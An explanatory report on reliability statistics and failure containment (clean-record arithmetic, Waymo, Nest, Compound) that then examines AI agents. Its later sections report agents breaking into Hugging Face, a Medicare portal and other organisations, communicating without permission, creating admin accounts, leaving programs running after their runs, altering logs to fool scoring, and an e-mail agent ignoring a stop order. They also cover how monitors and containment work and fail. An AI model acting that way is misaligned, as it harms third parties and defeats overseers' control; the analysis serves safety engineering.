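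### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a machine fails on any one trial with probability p, and no trial affects another. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. A tester who has just seen n clean trials can ask how large p could be before such a record becomes implausible. The usual threshold is a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

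p ≈ 3/n.

If a system completes n independent trials without failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. This approximation works well for more than about 30 trials. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to their fellow surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), as some surgeons claimed that no patient had died in their series of operations.

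| Trials without a failure | Failure rate that remains plausible | Failures at that rate in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | 1 |

The true rate may be much lower than the limit, or even zero, but the tester has no evidence for that. Nobody can learn much about rare failures from a handful of uses, such as the Patriot's 11 engagements in 2003.

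A thermostat that switches the heater on ten times a day takes a little over eight years to reach 30,000 trials without a failure. A test rig that operates the contact every ten seconds reaches that number in three and a half days, but it doesn't expose the contact to eight years of dust and damp.

A single failure in 30,000 trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 6,300, and it takes roughly 17,000 more trials without a failure to bring it back down. If engineers repair the fault, the machine is slightly different, and strictly speaking the count starts again.

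### Software that must almost never fail

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how much testing would be needed for programs that control aircraft or reactors. The strictest requirement in common use is a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, or one failure in about 10 billion hours. At that rate, a single test unit would run for over a million years, on average, before it failed. With 10,000 units running day and night, the average wait would be 114 years, and showing with 95 per cent confidence that the software met the requirement would take three times as long, if no failures occurred.

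Testers usually repair faults as they find them, so they could also plot how the failure rate falls with each repair and extend the line. Butler and Finelli tried this on an experimental program whose chance of failure per input had dropped from 98 per cent after the first repair to under 0.1 per cent after the sixth. At ten inputs a second, the line reached the target after 23 repairs, but the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years to find.

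Another hope was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. Suppose each of three versions makes an error once in a million runs, and the system runs them once a second. If the errors are unrelated, two versions will be wrong in the same run about once in 90 million hours. If the errors are related, the chance of a failure in any one hour could be as high as 1 in 100.

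In the best-known experiment on this question, John Knight and Nancy Leveson collected 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were unrelated, probably because programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult parts of a problem. Butler and Finelli add that such experiments can disprove that versions fail independently, but cannot prove that they do when the software is very reliable. If a shared error occurs on average once in 10 million hours, a test that lasts a century has about a 92 per cent chance of missing it.

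Their argument applies to systems that handle many inputs a second. If a program makes one decision a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing can reach the same standard in about 16 months. A thermostat is closer to that program than to a flight computer, and nobody needs one-in-a-billion reliability from it. A thermostat that reads the temperature once a minute for 20 years takes about 10.5 million readings, which a computer could simulate in 12 days at a tenth of a second each. But someone has to work out the right response to each reading, and the simulation includes only the weather, wiring and batteries that people put into it.

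Butler and Finelli saw two options and disliked both. Engineers could accept a reliability low enough to measure, or they could give up measuring it by experiment. Aviation largely chose the second. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, sets how thoroughly developers must specify, review and test a program, but assigns it no failure rate. Regulators therefore have good reasons for confidence in the software, but no figure for how often it will fail.

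Where testing is the main evidence, these calculations support the strict view's premise that nobody can be sure enough beforehand. They give less support to its remedy, supervision. A supervisor who fails one time in ten or one in a hundred reduces the risk tenfold or a hundredfold, but getting from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a billion takes a 100,000-fold reduction. Each independent limit reduces the risk by a similar factor, but a designer can add several.

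### What driverless mileage has settled

Cars face a less extreme version of this problem, and it has changed a lot in ten years. By 2015, Google's fleet, now Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Road crashes in the United States were then killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, that by the 3/n rule a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving non-stop at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

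Self-driving cars would have to drive about 11 billion miles to show that they were 20 per cent safer than human drivers, because it takes many deaths to distinguish a rate of 0.87 per 100 million miles from the human rate of 1.09. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe by test driving before release. They recommended pilot studies and regulations that change as evidence comes in.

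By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, close to their 275 million. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) gives the total up to September 2025. The last 50 million miles took about three months. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* describes two comparisons with human drivers, one by Waymo and one by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund.

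| | Waymo's analysis | IIHS study |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271 million, to June 2026 | 50 million, 2021 to 2024 |
| All crashes | Not compared here | 68% fewer |
| Crashes with an injury | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| Crashes with a serious injury or worse | 95% fewer | Not compared here |

Waymo's robotaxis had 1.28 crashes of all kinds per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to IIHS figures reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher than the human rate.

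Chance is unlikely to explain the gap in serious crashes between Waymo and human drivers. Waymo reports 95 per cent fewer than the human benchmark, which Clubic translates into 55 fewer crashes. Together, these figures imply about 58 crashes at the human rate and about 3 for Waymo. Even if 3 was a lucky count, Waymo's long-run average over the same distance is unlikely to be above 8, which would still be about 86 per cent below the benchmark.

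The weaker part is the benchmark. Waymo builds it from police reports in the areas where it drives, then raises the injury figures because people do not report every crash. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be roughly three quarters. According to Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním*, the company cautions that it hardly ever snows where its cars drive, and that the comparison cannot account for everything, such as the time of day. Other critics, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), object that the human benchmark includes old cars and distracted drivers, so much of the advantage may come from automatic emergency braking. They have a point about what explains the result, though the explanation matters less to a pedestrian. David Harkey, the president of the IIHS, says the United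 States does not collect crash data well enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

Nobody can yet make the comparison for deaths. Waymo's mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their figure was for a fleet with no deaths. *Data*, a news report on Waymo's record in Phoenix, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell, and an oncoming car struck and killed the rider. The human rate counts deaths regardless of fault, so this death belongs in Waymo's total.

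A fleet that drove about 580 million miles with no more than two deaths would pass the 95 per cent test against the national rate. Cars that were really 80 per cent safer would have about an 87 per cent chance of doing so. At its present pace, Waymo will reach that distance around the end of 2027. Even then, the comparison would favour Waymo, which has driven mostly in cities, because the national rate includes fast rural roads, where crashes kill more people per mile.

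These numbers became available only after the cars had been driving among the public for years. When Waymo opened its driverless service to everyone in Phoenix in October 2020, it had to judge the cars on other evidence, as it still does for each new version. It calls its crash data "retrospective validation" and decides that a version is ready on the basis of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, with evidence for each step. The 271 million miles also cover many versions of the software, so they are evidence about the present one only as far as it resembles the earlier ones.

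Averages per mile leave out fleet-wide failures. Waymo published its 127-million-mile figures only days before the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, and no one could have predicted from them that so many cars would stall at once waiting for remote staff.

### The same fault in every house

Thousands of identical machines accumulate experience quickly, but a fault in their shared software can affect them all in the same week. In December 2015 Nest sent its learning thermostats a software update with a fault that drained the battery until the device shut down. The fault affected all three generations of the thermostat, according to 9to5Google's *Nest software bug shuts down smart thermostats for many customers* (2016). Nest's co-founder Matt Rogers said that it "didn't show up for about two weeks", as AppleInsider's *Software bug shuts down Nest thermostats, turns off heating for unlucky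 customers* reports.

The journalist Nick Bilton had set his Nest thermostat to 70°F (21°C) overnight. His crying baby woke the family at four in the morning, when the room was at 64°F (18°C) and the thermostat was off, according to his account in NDTV's *Nest Thermostat Glitch Leaves Users in the Cold*. The phone app could not control the thermostat because its instructions went through the dead device. Engadget's *Software bug forced Nest thermostats offline* (2016) reports that owners had to restart their thermostats by hand.

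A healthy family at home had one cold night before the fault was corrected. Fine Homebuilding's *Nest Glitch Leaves Some Cold* (2016) notes that others could have fared much worse, such as owners of second homes whose pipes might freeze and older or ill people who cannot tolerate cold. The example house would have frozen after 44 hours at −10°C outdoors, long before the owner of a holiday home returned. Nest said it had fixed the problem for 99.5 per cent of its customers, but did not say how many thermostats had failed. If a million had been in use, the remaining 0.5 per cent would be 5,000 homes.

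An ordinary trial could easily have missed the fault. Suppose Nest had tried the update in 10,000 homes for a week without a failure. By the 3/n rule, those 70,000 days would put the failure rate below 1 in 23,000 per day. But the rule holds only if the trials resemble the later use, and this trial would have been too short, because the fault took two weeks to appear.

A shared fault also makes help harder to get. If a town has 10,000 thermostats that each fail independently, once in 20 years on average, one or two fail on a typical day, and the local heating engineers can cope. If one bad update every 20 years causes all the failures instead, 10,000 homes go cold in the same week. Each thermostat fails just as often in both cases, but in the second the neighbour with the key may have no heating either, and no engineer is free for days.

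### Compound and the limit that moved

Owners of a Nest thermostat could restart it at the wall, but users of Compound can't fix a fault on their own. Compound is a lending service that runs as a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain. People deposit cryptocurrency in it or borrow from it, and a program called the Comptroller also pays them rewards in a token called COMP. Anyone can watch the payments, but changing the program takes a vote of the token's holders, so if the rewards go wrong, no one can correct the program until a vote takes effect.

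On 29 September 2021, an update to Compound called Proposal 62 took effect. It let voters change how lenders and borrowers split the rewards, which they had previously shared equally. Several community members had checked the code, according to Tally, which publishes a newsletter on such votes. But one comparison in the code used "greater than" instead of "greater than or equal to", and the Comptroller credited some users with far too many tokens. Within hours they had claimed about 168,000 tokens, worth around 50 million dollars, according to The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded*.

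Robert Leshner, the founder of the company that built Compound, announced that users could take at most 280,000 tokens, worth about 80 million dollars. The Comptroller could pay out only the tokens it held, and most of the reward tokens were in a separate program, the Reservoir. After users took 168,000 tokens, 112,000 were left.

Nobody could stop those from going too. Under Compound's published rules, a proposal spends two days in review and three days in a vote, then waits in the Timelock, a program that delays approved changes. The whole process takes at least seven days. BeInCrypto, a news site, reports Leshner's explanation that nobody had administrative controls to bypass it.

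The bound of 280,000 proved too low. The number of tokens the Reservoir can send to the Comptroller grows at a steady rate, but they move only when somebody triggers the transfer, which any user can do. On 3 October someone triggered it for the first time in about two months. This sent about 202,000 more tokens to the faulty program and raised the most that users could take to over 480,000.

In the terms of damage potential, Leshner had correctly identified when the system would run out of means, given what it held that day. The calculation also needed everything that could flow in before a correction took effect:

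largest possible loss = amount held at the start + amount that can arrive before the correction.

Both amounts were public. An owner makes the same mistake if she expects a stuck heater to stop when its oil runs out but forgets that more oil is due to be delivered.

According to Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards*, the delay was there to prevent anyone from rushing malicious code through and to take the company out of its central role in decisions. Depositors who see a dangerous proposal have a week to withdraw their money. If the company could rewrite the program in an hour, so could a thief who stole its keys. But the wait also delays the repair of a faulty change that has already taken effect, and Proposal 62 had gone through the full process without anyone catching its error.

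Compound could have let a small group pause reward payments without letting it change the program. The group could have acted on the first day. If its members had abused this power, users would have waited longer for their rewards, but their deposits would have been safe. Changes to the program could still have taken seven days.

The first proposed repair, Proposal 63, was cancelled. Its successor passed on 7 October and took effect that Saturday, ten days after the fault. Blockworks reports that users returned about 163,000 tokens, but recovering them depended on the recipients choosing to give them back. Leshner said the episode did not cast doubt on whether such services could run safely, and that communities needed better ways of introducing changes. Compound's newsletter pointed readers to proposals for stricter reviews and a more robust way to deploy code. Leshner was right about where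 the error came from, but an ordinary programming mistake became this expensive only because nobody could correct it for a week.

### Releasing a change so that it can fail

Engineers who maintain large fleets of machines now assume that some faulty changes will pass every test, so they try to ensure that such a change reaches few machines at first, reverses automatically, or runs out of resources early.

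In a staged release, the manufacturer sends the change to perhaps 1 per cent of the machines, waits, and compares them with the rest before moving to 10 per cent and then to all. If a fault affects one device in 1,000, a first stage of 1,000 devices has about a 63 per cent chance of including at least one that fails. A stage of 3,000 raises that chance to 95 per cent. Each stage must also last long enough for the slowest fault to appear. For Nest that would have meant more than two weeks, and three stages of three weeks would have taken over two months. That delay is acceptable for a new feature but not for an urgent security repair, because attackers may already be using the flaw.

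The order in which homes get the thermostat also matters. Its maker could begin with occupied houses in mild weather and leave holiday homes until spring. Kalra and Paddock's pilot studies apply the same idea to cars. Waymo moved in the other direction in May 2026, withdrawing its cars from freeways in Phoenix and other cities to improve how they handled construction sites, although federal data showed no construction-site crashes in Phoenix.

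Automatic rollback deals with the time to correction, and on a household device it typically works like this:

1. The device keeps the old program in one part of its memory and stores the new one in another.
2. It restarts on the new program and starts a timer.
3. The new program has to pass set checks, for example that it can read the temperature and switch the heater.
4. If a check fails, or the timer runs out first, the device restarts on the old program.

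The Nest update would have passed those checks. The device would also have had to track its battery for weeks and roll back to the old program while it still had enough charge to restart. Rolling back can also do harm, as it did when Knight's staff removed their new software, so engineers need to test the rollback as carefully as the update. Rollback would not have recovered the tokens that Compound's users had already claimed.

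Using different designs protects against a fault that identical copies would share. Separately written programs tend to share errors, so a backup that works on another principle is usually better than a second program. For the house, the backup could be a mechanical frost thermostat, a bimetal switch set to 5°C. The installer wires it in parallel with the learning thermostat, not in series like the tank's cut-out, so that either one can turn the heating on. The frost thermostat costs little, and software updates can't affect it. A fleet's owner can get some of the same protection by leaving a tenth of the machines on the previous version for a few months.

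A limit on what one run can spend works even if nobody has foreseen the fault. Compound's Reservoir released about 3,300 tokens a day, judging by its backlog. A separate program that capped total payments at 10,000 tokens a day would have held the loss to about 100,000 over the ten days. The cap has to be well above the average because users can save up rewards and claim them together. Even then, some honest claims would have had to wait on busy days.

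Spending limits also make test results more useful. Suppose an automated purchasing system has completed 30,000 runs without a failure, and its owner plans a million more. The 3/n rule allows for up to about 100 failures but doesn't estimate how much each would cost. If no run can spend more than 100 dollars, 100 failures would cost at most 10,000 dollars in total.

That sum is right only if the runs fail separately. If 10,000 are running at once and a bad update affects them all, the loss could reach a million dollars within the hour. The owner therefore needs a second limit on what all the runs together can spend in an hour or a day, and it has to block payments by itself, which Knight's limit did not do. If the money comes from a prepaid account, automatic top-ups must be off.

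## Whether AI agents meet the conditions a thermostat meets

An AI agent is a program built on a language model, the technology behind chatbots. It receives a goal and a set of tools, such as a web browser, a command line or an e-mail account. It chooses an action, reads the result and chooses the next one until it finishes, gives up or is stopped. This is a closed loop like the thermostat's, but a thermostat can only open or close a contact, while an agent can do whatever its tools and passwords allow, in an order nobody specified beforehand.

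People now leave AI agents alone for hours. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes tools that take jobs from a queue or a schedule, so that a person steps in only when something fails. The owner of such an agent is much like the homeowner who leaves at eight, and the safety engineers' five conditions are a fair test of whether the agent should be left unattended.

### How long agents run unwatched

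Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the most detailed public figures, which cover Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Anthropic timed each turn, from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell slightly. The figures cover only interactive sessions, so they exclude jobs scheduled to run overnight.

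By default, Claude Code waits for approval before each action, which keeps the user in the loop. New users switched this off completely in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for beginners. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical details or corrections. Anthropic concludes that people stop approving each step and start watching instead, which would put them on the loop. The figures are consistent with this, but they don't measure how many faults users missed or whether users who didn't interrupt were watching.

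Anthropic also classified nearly a million individual actions by its customers' agents. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of them, and only 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an e-mail to a customer. Claude did the classifying, and Anthropic could not see everything its customers had built around the model. Human involvement fell from 87 per cent of actions in the simplest tasks to 67 per cent in the most complex, probably in part because people do not want to approve hundreds of steps.

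Any single step is unlikely to be irreversible, but a run has many steps, so it is more likely to include one that is. If an agent takes 200 actions and each has an independent 0.8 per cent chance of being irreversible, about four runs in five include at least one. In practice such actions probably cluster, so many runs have none and a few have dozens.

### What a time horizon measures

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, rates them by their time horizon. It measures how long skilled people take over each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then runs the model on the same tasks. A curve fitted to the results gives the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes:

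p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's first estimate of h for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes. The estimated length for an 80 per cent chance of success was only 27 minutes, which makes β about 0.58. If the same curve held up to 99 per cent, the length would be about seven seconds. That last figure is not a literal estimate, because METR's tasks were not built to measure it, but a five-hour horizon is clearly weak evidence that a model can work dependably.

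Newer models have much longer horizons. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

A 50 per cent success rate is tolerable when somebody checks the work along the way. Suppose a job has eight steps and the agent gets each one right 91.7 per cent of the time, and so completes the whole job correctly half the time. If a person checks each step and has the agent redo the bad ones, the job takes about 8.7 steps on average. If she checks only at the end, it takes about two full attempts, or 16 steps, because a mistake in the second step, for example, spoils the six that follow. If she doesn't check at all, half of the finished jobs are wrong and she doesn't know which.

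Anthropic compared its 45-minute turns with METR's five-hour horizon and concluded that users give agents less freedom than the models can handle. It acknowledged that the two aren't directly comparable, since METR counts the time a person would need and Anthropic counts the time the agent runs. The conclusion also depends on using the horizon at which the model succeeds 50 per cent of the time. A user who wants work she can rely on without checking would start from the 27-minute horizon, at which it succeeds 80 per cent of the time.

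METR's tests also count harmless and destructive failures alike. An agent that writes a buggy program and an agent that wipes a disk have both failed the task, and nothing of value is at stake in either case. The tests don't measure how often agents do damage while attempting a task, and the best evidence on that comes from accidents.

### From the event to its discovery

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran the tests with some safeguards off, on computers that it had meant to isolate from the internet and from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Between 11 and 13 July,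 agents got into parts of Hugging Face's internal systems. The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both safety organisations, found that the agents were mainly seeking information about how the test was scored.

Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July and disclosed the break-in three days later. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026) and made this public the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

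| Incident | When agents got in | When the developer knew | Whether the victim noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Yes, within about two days |
| Australian Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | No, it learned from OpenAI in September |
| Three organisations, during Anthropic's tests | From April | By late July | Two of the three did not |
| Several Indian organisations | Not public | Not public | No, they learned from the developers |

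The Australian case has the fullest timeline because e-mails and text messages about it were tabled in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the events. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. The agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurer, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI recorded the incident 54 days later, during a review of past runs, and took another 29 days to e-mail the agency that runs the portal. The message went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it a day and a half later. They took the portal offline on 15 September, 88 days after the break-in.

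OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay and wanted investigators to find out why government systems had missed the intrusion.

Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had hacked three organisations during tests, the earliest in April. Hindustan Times' *The two kinds of AI attacker CERT-In flagged* reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs, and cites a press report that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a security test. CERT-In, the Indian government's computer emergency team, announced on 15 October that developers had admitted to similar intrusions in India. Agents had read business records that included personal information, but none of the Indian organisations had noticed, according to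 The Indian Express' *How rogue AI agents targeted Indian firms and accessed sensitive data*.

These cases come from developers who looked through their own records, and mostly from tests with weaker safeguards than customers get, so they can't be used to estimate how often ordinary agents break into things. In several of them, though, no one knew about the intrusion for weeks or months.

The time to harm can be much shorter. Aryan reports in *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent* that CERT-In also investigated criminals who use AI agents to attack Indian companies, and found that the time to impact had dropped from days to a few hours. An agent with the same skills and a harmful aim could have finished long before anyone at OpenAI or in Canberra knew it had started. So agents that can reach other people's systems currently fail the engineers' condition on time.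 The condition is easier to meet for a programming agent that can change only one folder on its owner's laptop, since an error there usually does nothing until somebody uses the program.

### Noticing early and understanding late

Faster alarms alone would not have solved OpenAI's problem, because its staff saw signs long before July. The first message between agents dates from 12 May, during training. Later that month, an internal team noticed such messages and some forbidden internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and responders traced the activity to a security test, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it. A week later the agents' traffic crashed an internal service. Staff took it offline, closed the holes they knew of, and resumed the tests on 7 July, but the agents were back on the internet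 the next day.

In the terms used for the thermostat, people took about two weeks to notice the problem and about eight more to understand it. Those in charge of the response in July did not know that agents were cooperating, so they repaired a server without fixing the cause.

OpenAI has since required live monitoring of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or testing. A second AI system reads the notes a model writes to itself before acting, and pages a person if it finds something dangerous. For the most severe alerts, that person is expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a good rule for a confused responder because uncertainty leads to a pause. But it still depends on somebody answering the page, and OpenAI describes fully automatic shutdown as a goal it is working towards.

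OpenAI also claims that its current monitors would have paged its security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitoring knowing how this incident had unfolded, so the claim is weaker evidence about how the monitors would handle the next one.

False alarms make live review harder. Anthropic's figure of three organisations broken into during 141,000 test runs works out to about one break-in per 47,000 runs, if each involved a single run. At that rate, a monitor that catches every break-in but wrongly flags one harmless run in 1,000 would give its staff about 47 false alarms for each real one, and they would be tempted to dismiss the real one too.

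Review after the event cannot prevent the first intrusion, but it can find patterns that no single alert reveals. Developers discovered most of the cases in the table this way. At ten minutes a run, one person would need about twelve working years to read Anthropic's 141,000 runs, so models do most of the reading. Wijk and colleagues had six days to review about 1,300 long transcripts, and left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

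The investigators also found that agents had tampered with some of the evidence. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, the record of an action differed in places from what the agent had run. All the alterations they found were small tests, and the agents' notes mentioned fooling the test's scoring program rather than people, but the investigators could not rule out having missed others. A log is useful for later review only if the agent cannot write to it.

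### Limits outside the model

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, described on social media how she had let an agent called OpenClaw sort her e-mail. She had told it to suggest what to delete and wait for her approval, but it started deleting anyway. She messaged it from her phone to stop, and it continued until she ran to the computer and shut the program down. By her account, the mailbox was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation, and her instruction to wait was lost.

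This is one person's account, but the mechanism is familiar. Her approval rule was an instruction that the model had to retain and apply, so the rule failed when the model lost it. Her stop command went to the same model, much as the homeowner's phone could only send instructions to a thermostat whose contact had welded shut. She needed a button that acted on the program without going through the model.

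Engineers can build such limits because a language model does not act directly. It produces a request, such as "delete message 412", which an ordinary program carries out. That program, or the service it calls, can refuse. CERT-In similarly recommends that developers enforce an agent's limits through network controls as well as instructions to the model, and end the run automatically if the agent reaches someone else's system.

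An approval gate is a list of actions that the program will not carry out until a person agrees, so if nobody answers, those actions don't happen. By Anthropic's figures, a gate for irreversible actions only would interrupt a run of 200 actions once or twice, so the person might actually read each request. In *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls* (Aryan, 2026), Atul Arya, who runs a technology company, recommends letting agents act freely on low-risk tasks that are easy to undo and keeping a person in the loop for anything consequential or irreversible.

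Someone still has to decide which actions count as irreversible. Moving an e-mail to a bin that empties after 30 days can be undone until then. Reading a confidential file changes nothing on the disk, but the owner can never take the contents back. The approval also has to come through a channel that only the person can use. OpenAI describes an agent that questioned in its notes whether it was allowed to attack a real company's systems. Another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated it as authorisation and continued.

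Expiring permissions limit how long a mistake can last. Instead of the owner's password, the agent gets a temporary key that might open one folder for one hour. After that, the service that holds the folder rejects the key, even if nobody has noticed a problem. CERT-In recommends a short-lived, limited identity for each run, according to NDTV's *AI Agents Accessed Indian Firms' Data Without Permission, Government Says*. Expiry dates work only for keys that the owner issues. In the Indian cases the agents used credentials that the victims had left exposed, which an expiry date on the agent's own key would not have affected.

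Caps limit how much an agent can do before someone checks on it. If a mail agent deletes five messages a second and its owner needs ten minutes to reach the computer, she loses 3,000 messages. With a cap of 50 deletions an hour, she loses 50. A spending limit works the same way.

The agents need a limit on their combined activity, as they do on their combined spending. The 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in five days, or about 58 each. A limit of 100 a day per agent would have stopped few of them, but they would have hit a limit on the total early. OpenAI expected no messages in this test, so the right limit on the total was zero.

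### Stopping and undoing

An agent can usually stop safely, because a half-written program or report does no harm and can be finished later. The exceptions are jobs that leave something inconsistent if they stop partway, such as a transfer that has left one account but not reached the other, and jobs that other people depend on minute by minute.

However, what an agent starts may remain after the agent stops. In OpenAI's tests, some agents left behind small programs that sent information to other agents after their own runs had ended. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, along with much else. To stop a run properly, the owner needs a list of everything it started, made by a system that does not rely on the agent.

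An agent should also be able to stop when it cannot succeed. If a furnace cannot warm a house enough, the thermostat leaves it on and does nothing else. An agent that is failing tries something different, which makes it useful but is also what went wrong in July. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the security test, and some of those may have had no solution. The 198 tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. OpenAI now rewards models in training for reporting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping.

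In Anthropic's data, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which is somewhat encouraging. But a model's ability to stop itself is not an independent limit, because the same misjudgement that leads it into trouble may also keep it from asking.

Undo works best for files. Many programming tools save a checkpoint before each change, so the user can go back to any earlier state, and a database can keep hourly copies. The agent must not be able to alter these copies, or one mistake may destroy them along with the originals. A checkpoint can't take back what has left the owner's systems, such as a sent e-mail or the records that agents read in India.

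### Tests in one setting and work in another

After the July incident, OpenAI measured how often its model tried to compromise the computers around it when it faced the security tasks. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. The behaviour therefore depends on both the model and its setting, so a clean record in one setting is weak evidence about another. Yue, for example, had tried her agent for weeks on a small practice mailbox, where it worked well.

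The 3/n rule for clean records also assumes that one trial does not affect another. Agents that pass messages break this assumption, because one agent's discovery changes what hundreds of others do next.

OpenAI's review of its training records found that attempts to cheat and to communicate without permission became more common as training went on. An agent's maker may also replace the model several times a year, and the count of clean runs restarts each time.

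### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI stopped the security tests on 20 July and by 25 July had shut down all work with the research model that led the attack. Over the summer it also paused reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, for the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

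OpenAI resumed work case by case. Each project needed the new live monitoring and stronger isolation from the internet and other computers. OpenAI also wanted more evidence about the models' behaviour from smaller training runs before it restarted the largest one.

The new terms did not prevent another escape. Around 20 September, a little over three weeks after the restart, a research model gained limited internet access during training. OpenAI contained it and paused again, for 11 days and more broadly than before. Before resuming, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. They found ways out and ways to communicate across the barriers, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the flaws, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed on 1 October with internet access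 blocked.

The second escape was much less damaging than the first, which suggests that the summer's changes helped. But OpenAI set the terms itself, and outsiders have checked only part of the result. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found new weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

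### Whether a limit stays independent of a capable agent

People who think that limits are enough can point out that few were in place. In July OpenAI had not applied its live monitors to the tests, had deliberately turned off safeguards, and had let supposedly separate agents share one service. CERT-In traced the Indian intrusions to conventional weaknesses, such as passwords left in published code. On this view, the accidents show that developers skipped precautions the engineers already knew about, and the remedy is to apply them. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion, calling for several overlapping, independent controls so that an agent has to defeat all of them.

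The opposing view is that a capable agent undermines the assumption behind that arithmetic. Suppose a system has three limits, and each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a gap in a given limit. A faulty water heater does not search for gaps, so it gets past all three limits only if they happen to fail together, about once in a trillion times. An agent that finds the first gap can keep what it has gained and start on the second, so it needs about 30,000 attempts on average, or 25 each if 1,200 agents share what they find. The agent's search connects the limits even if they share no parts.

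Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. One of the three investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. The hundredfold reduction is less reassuring when agents cooperate. Reducing the 700 attackers a hundredfold would still leave seven, and the attack on Hugging Face began with credentials that a single agent had found.

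The argument about searching applies only to limits that have gaps. An agent cannot spend money from an empty prepaid account or use a password that exists nowhere on its network, and a computer with no connection to any other is even harder to escape. These limits depend on what the agent lacks rather than on a program that examines each request, so greater skill helps the agent much less. OpenAI moved in this direction when it blocked internet access for training.

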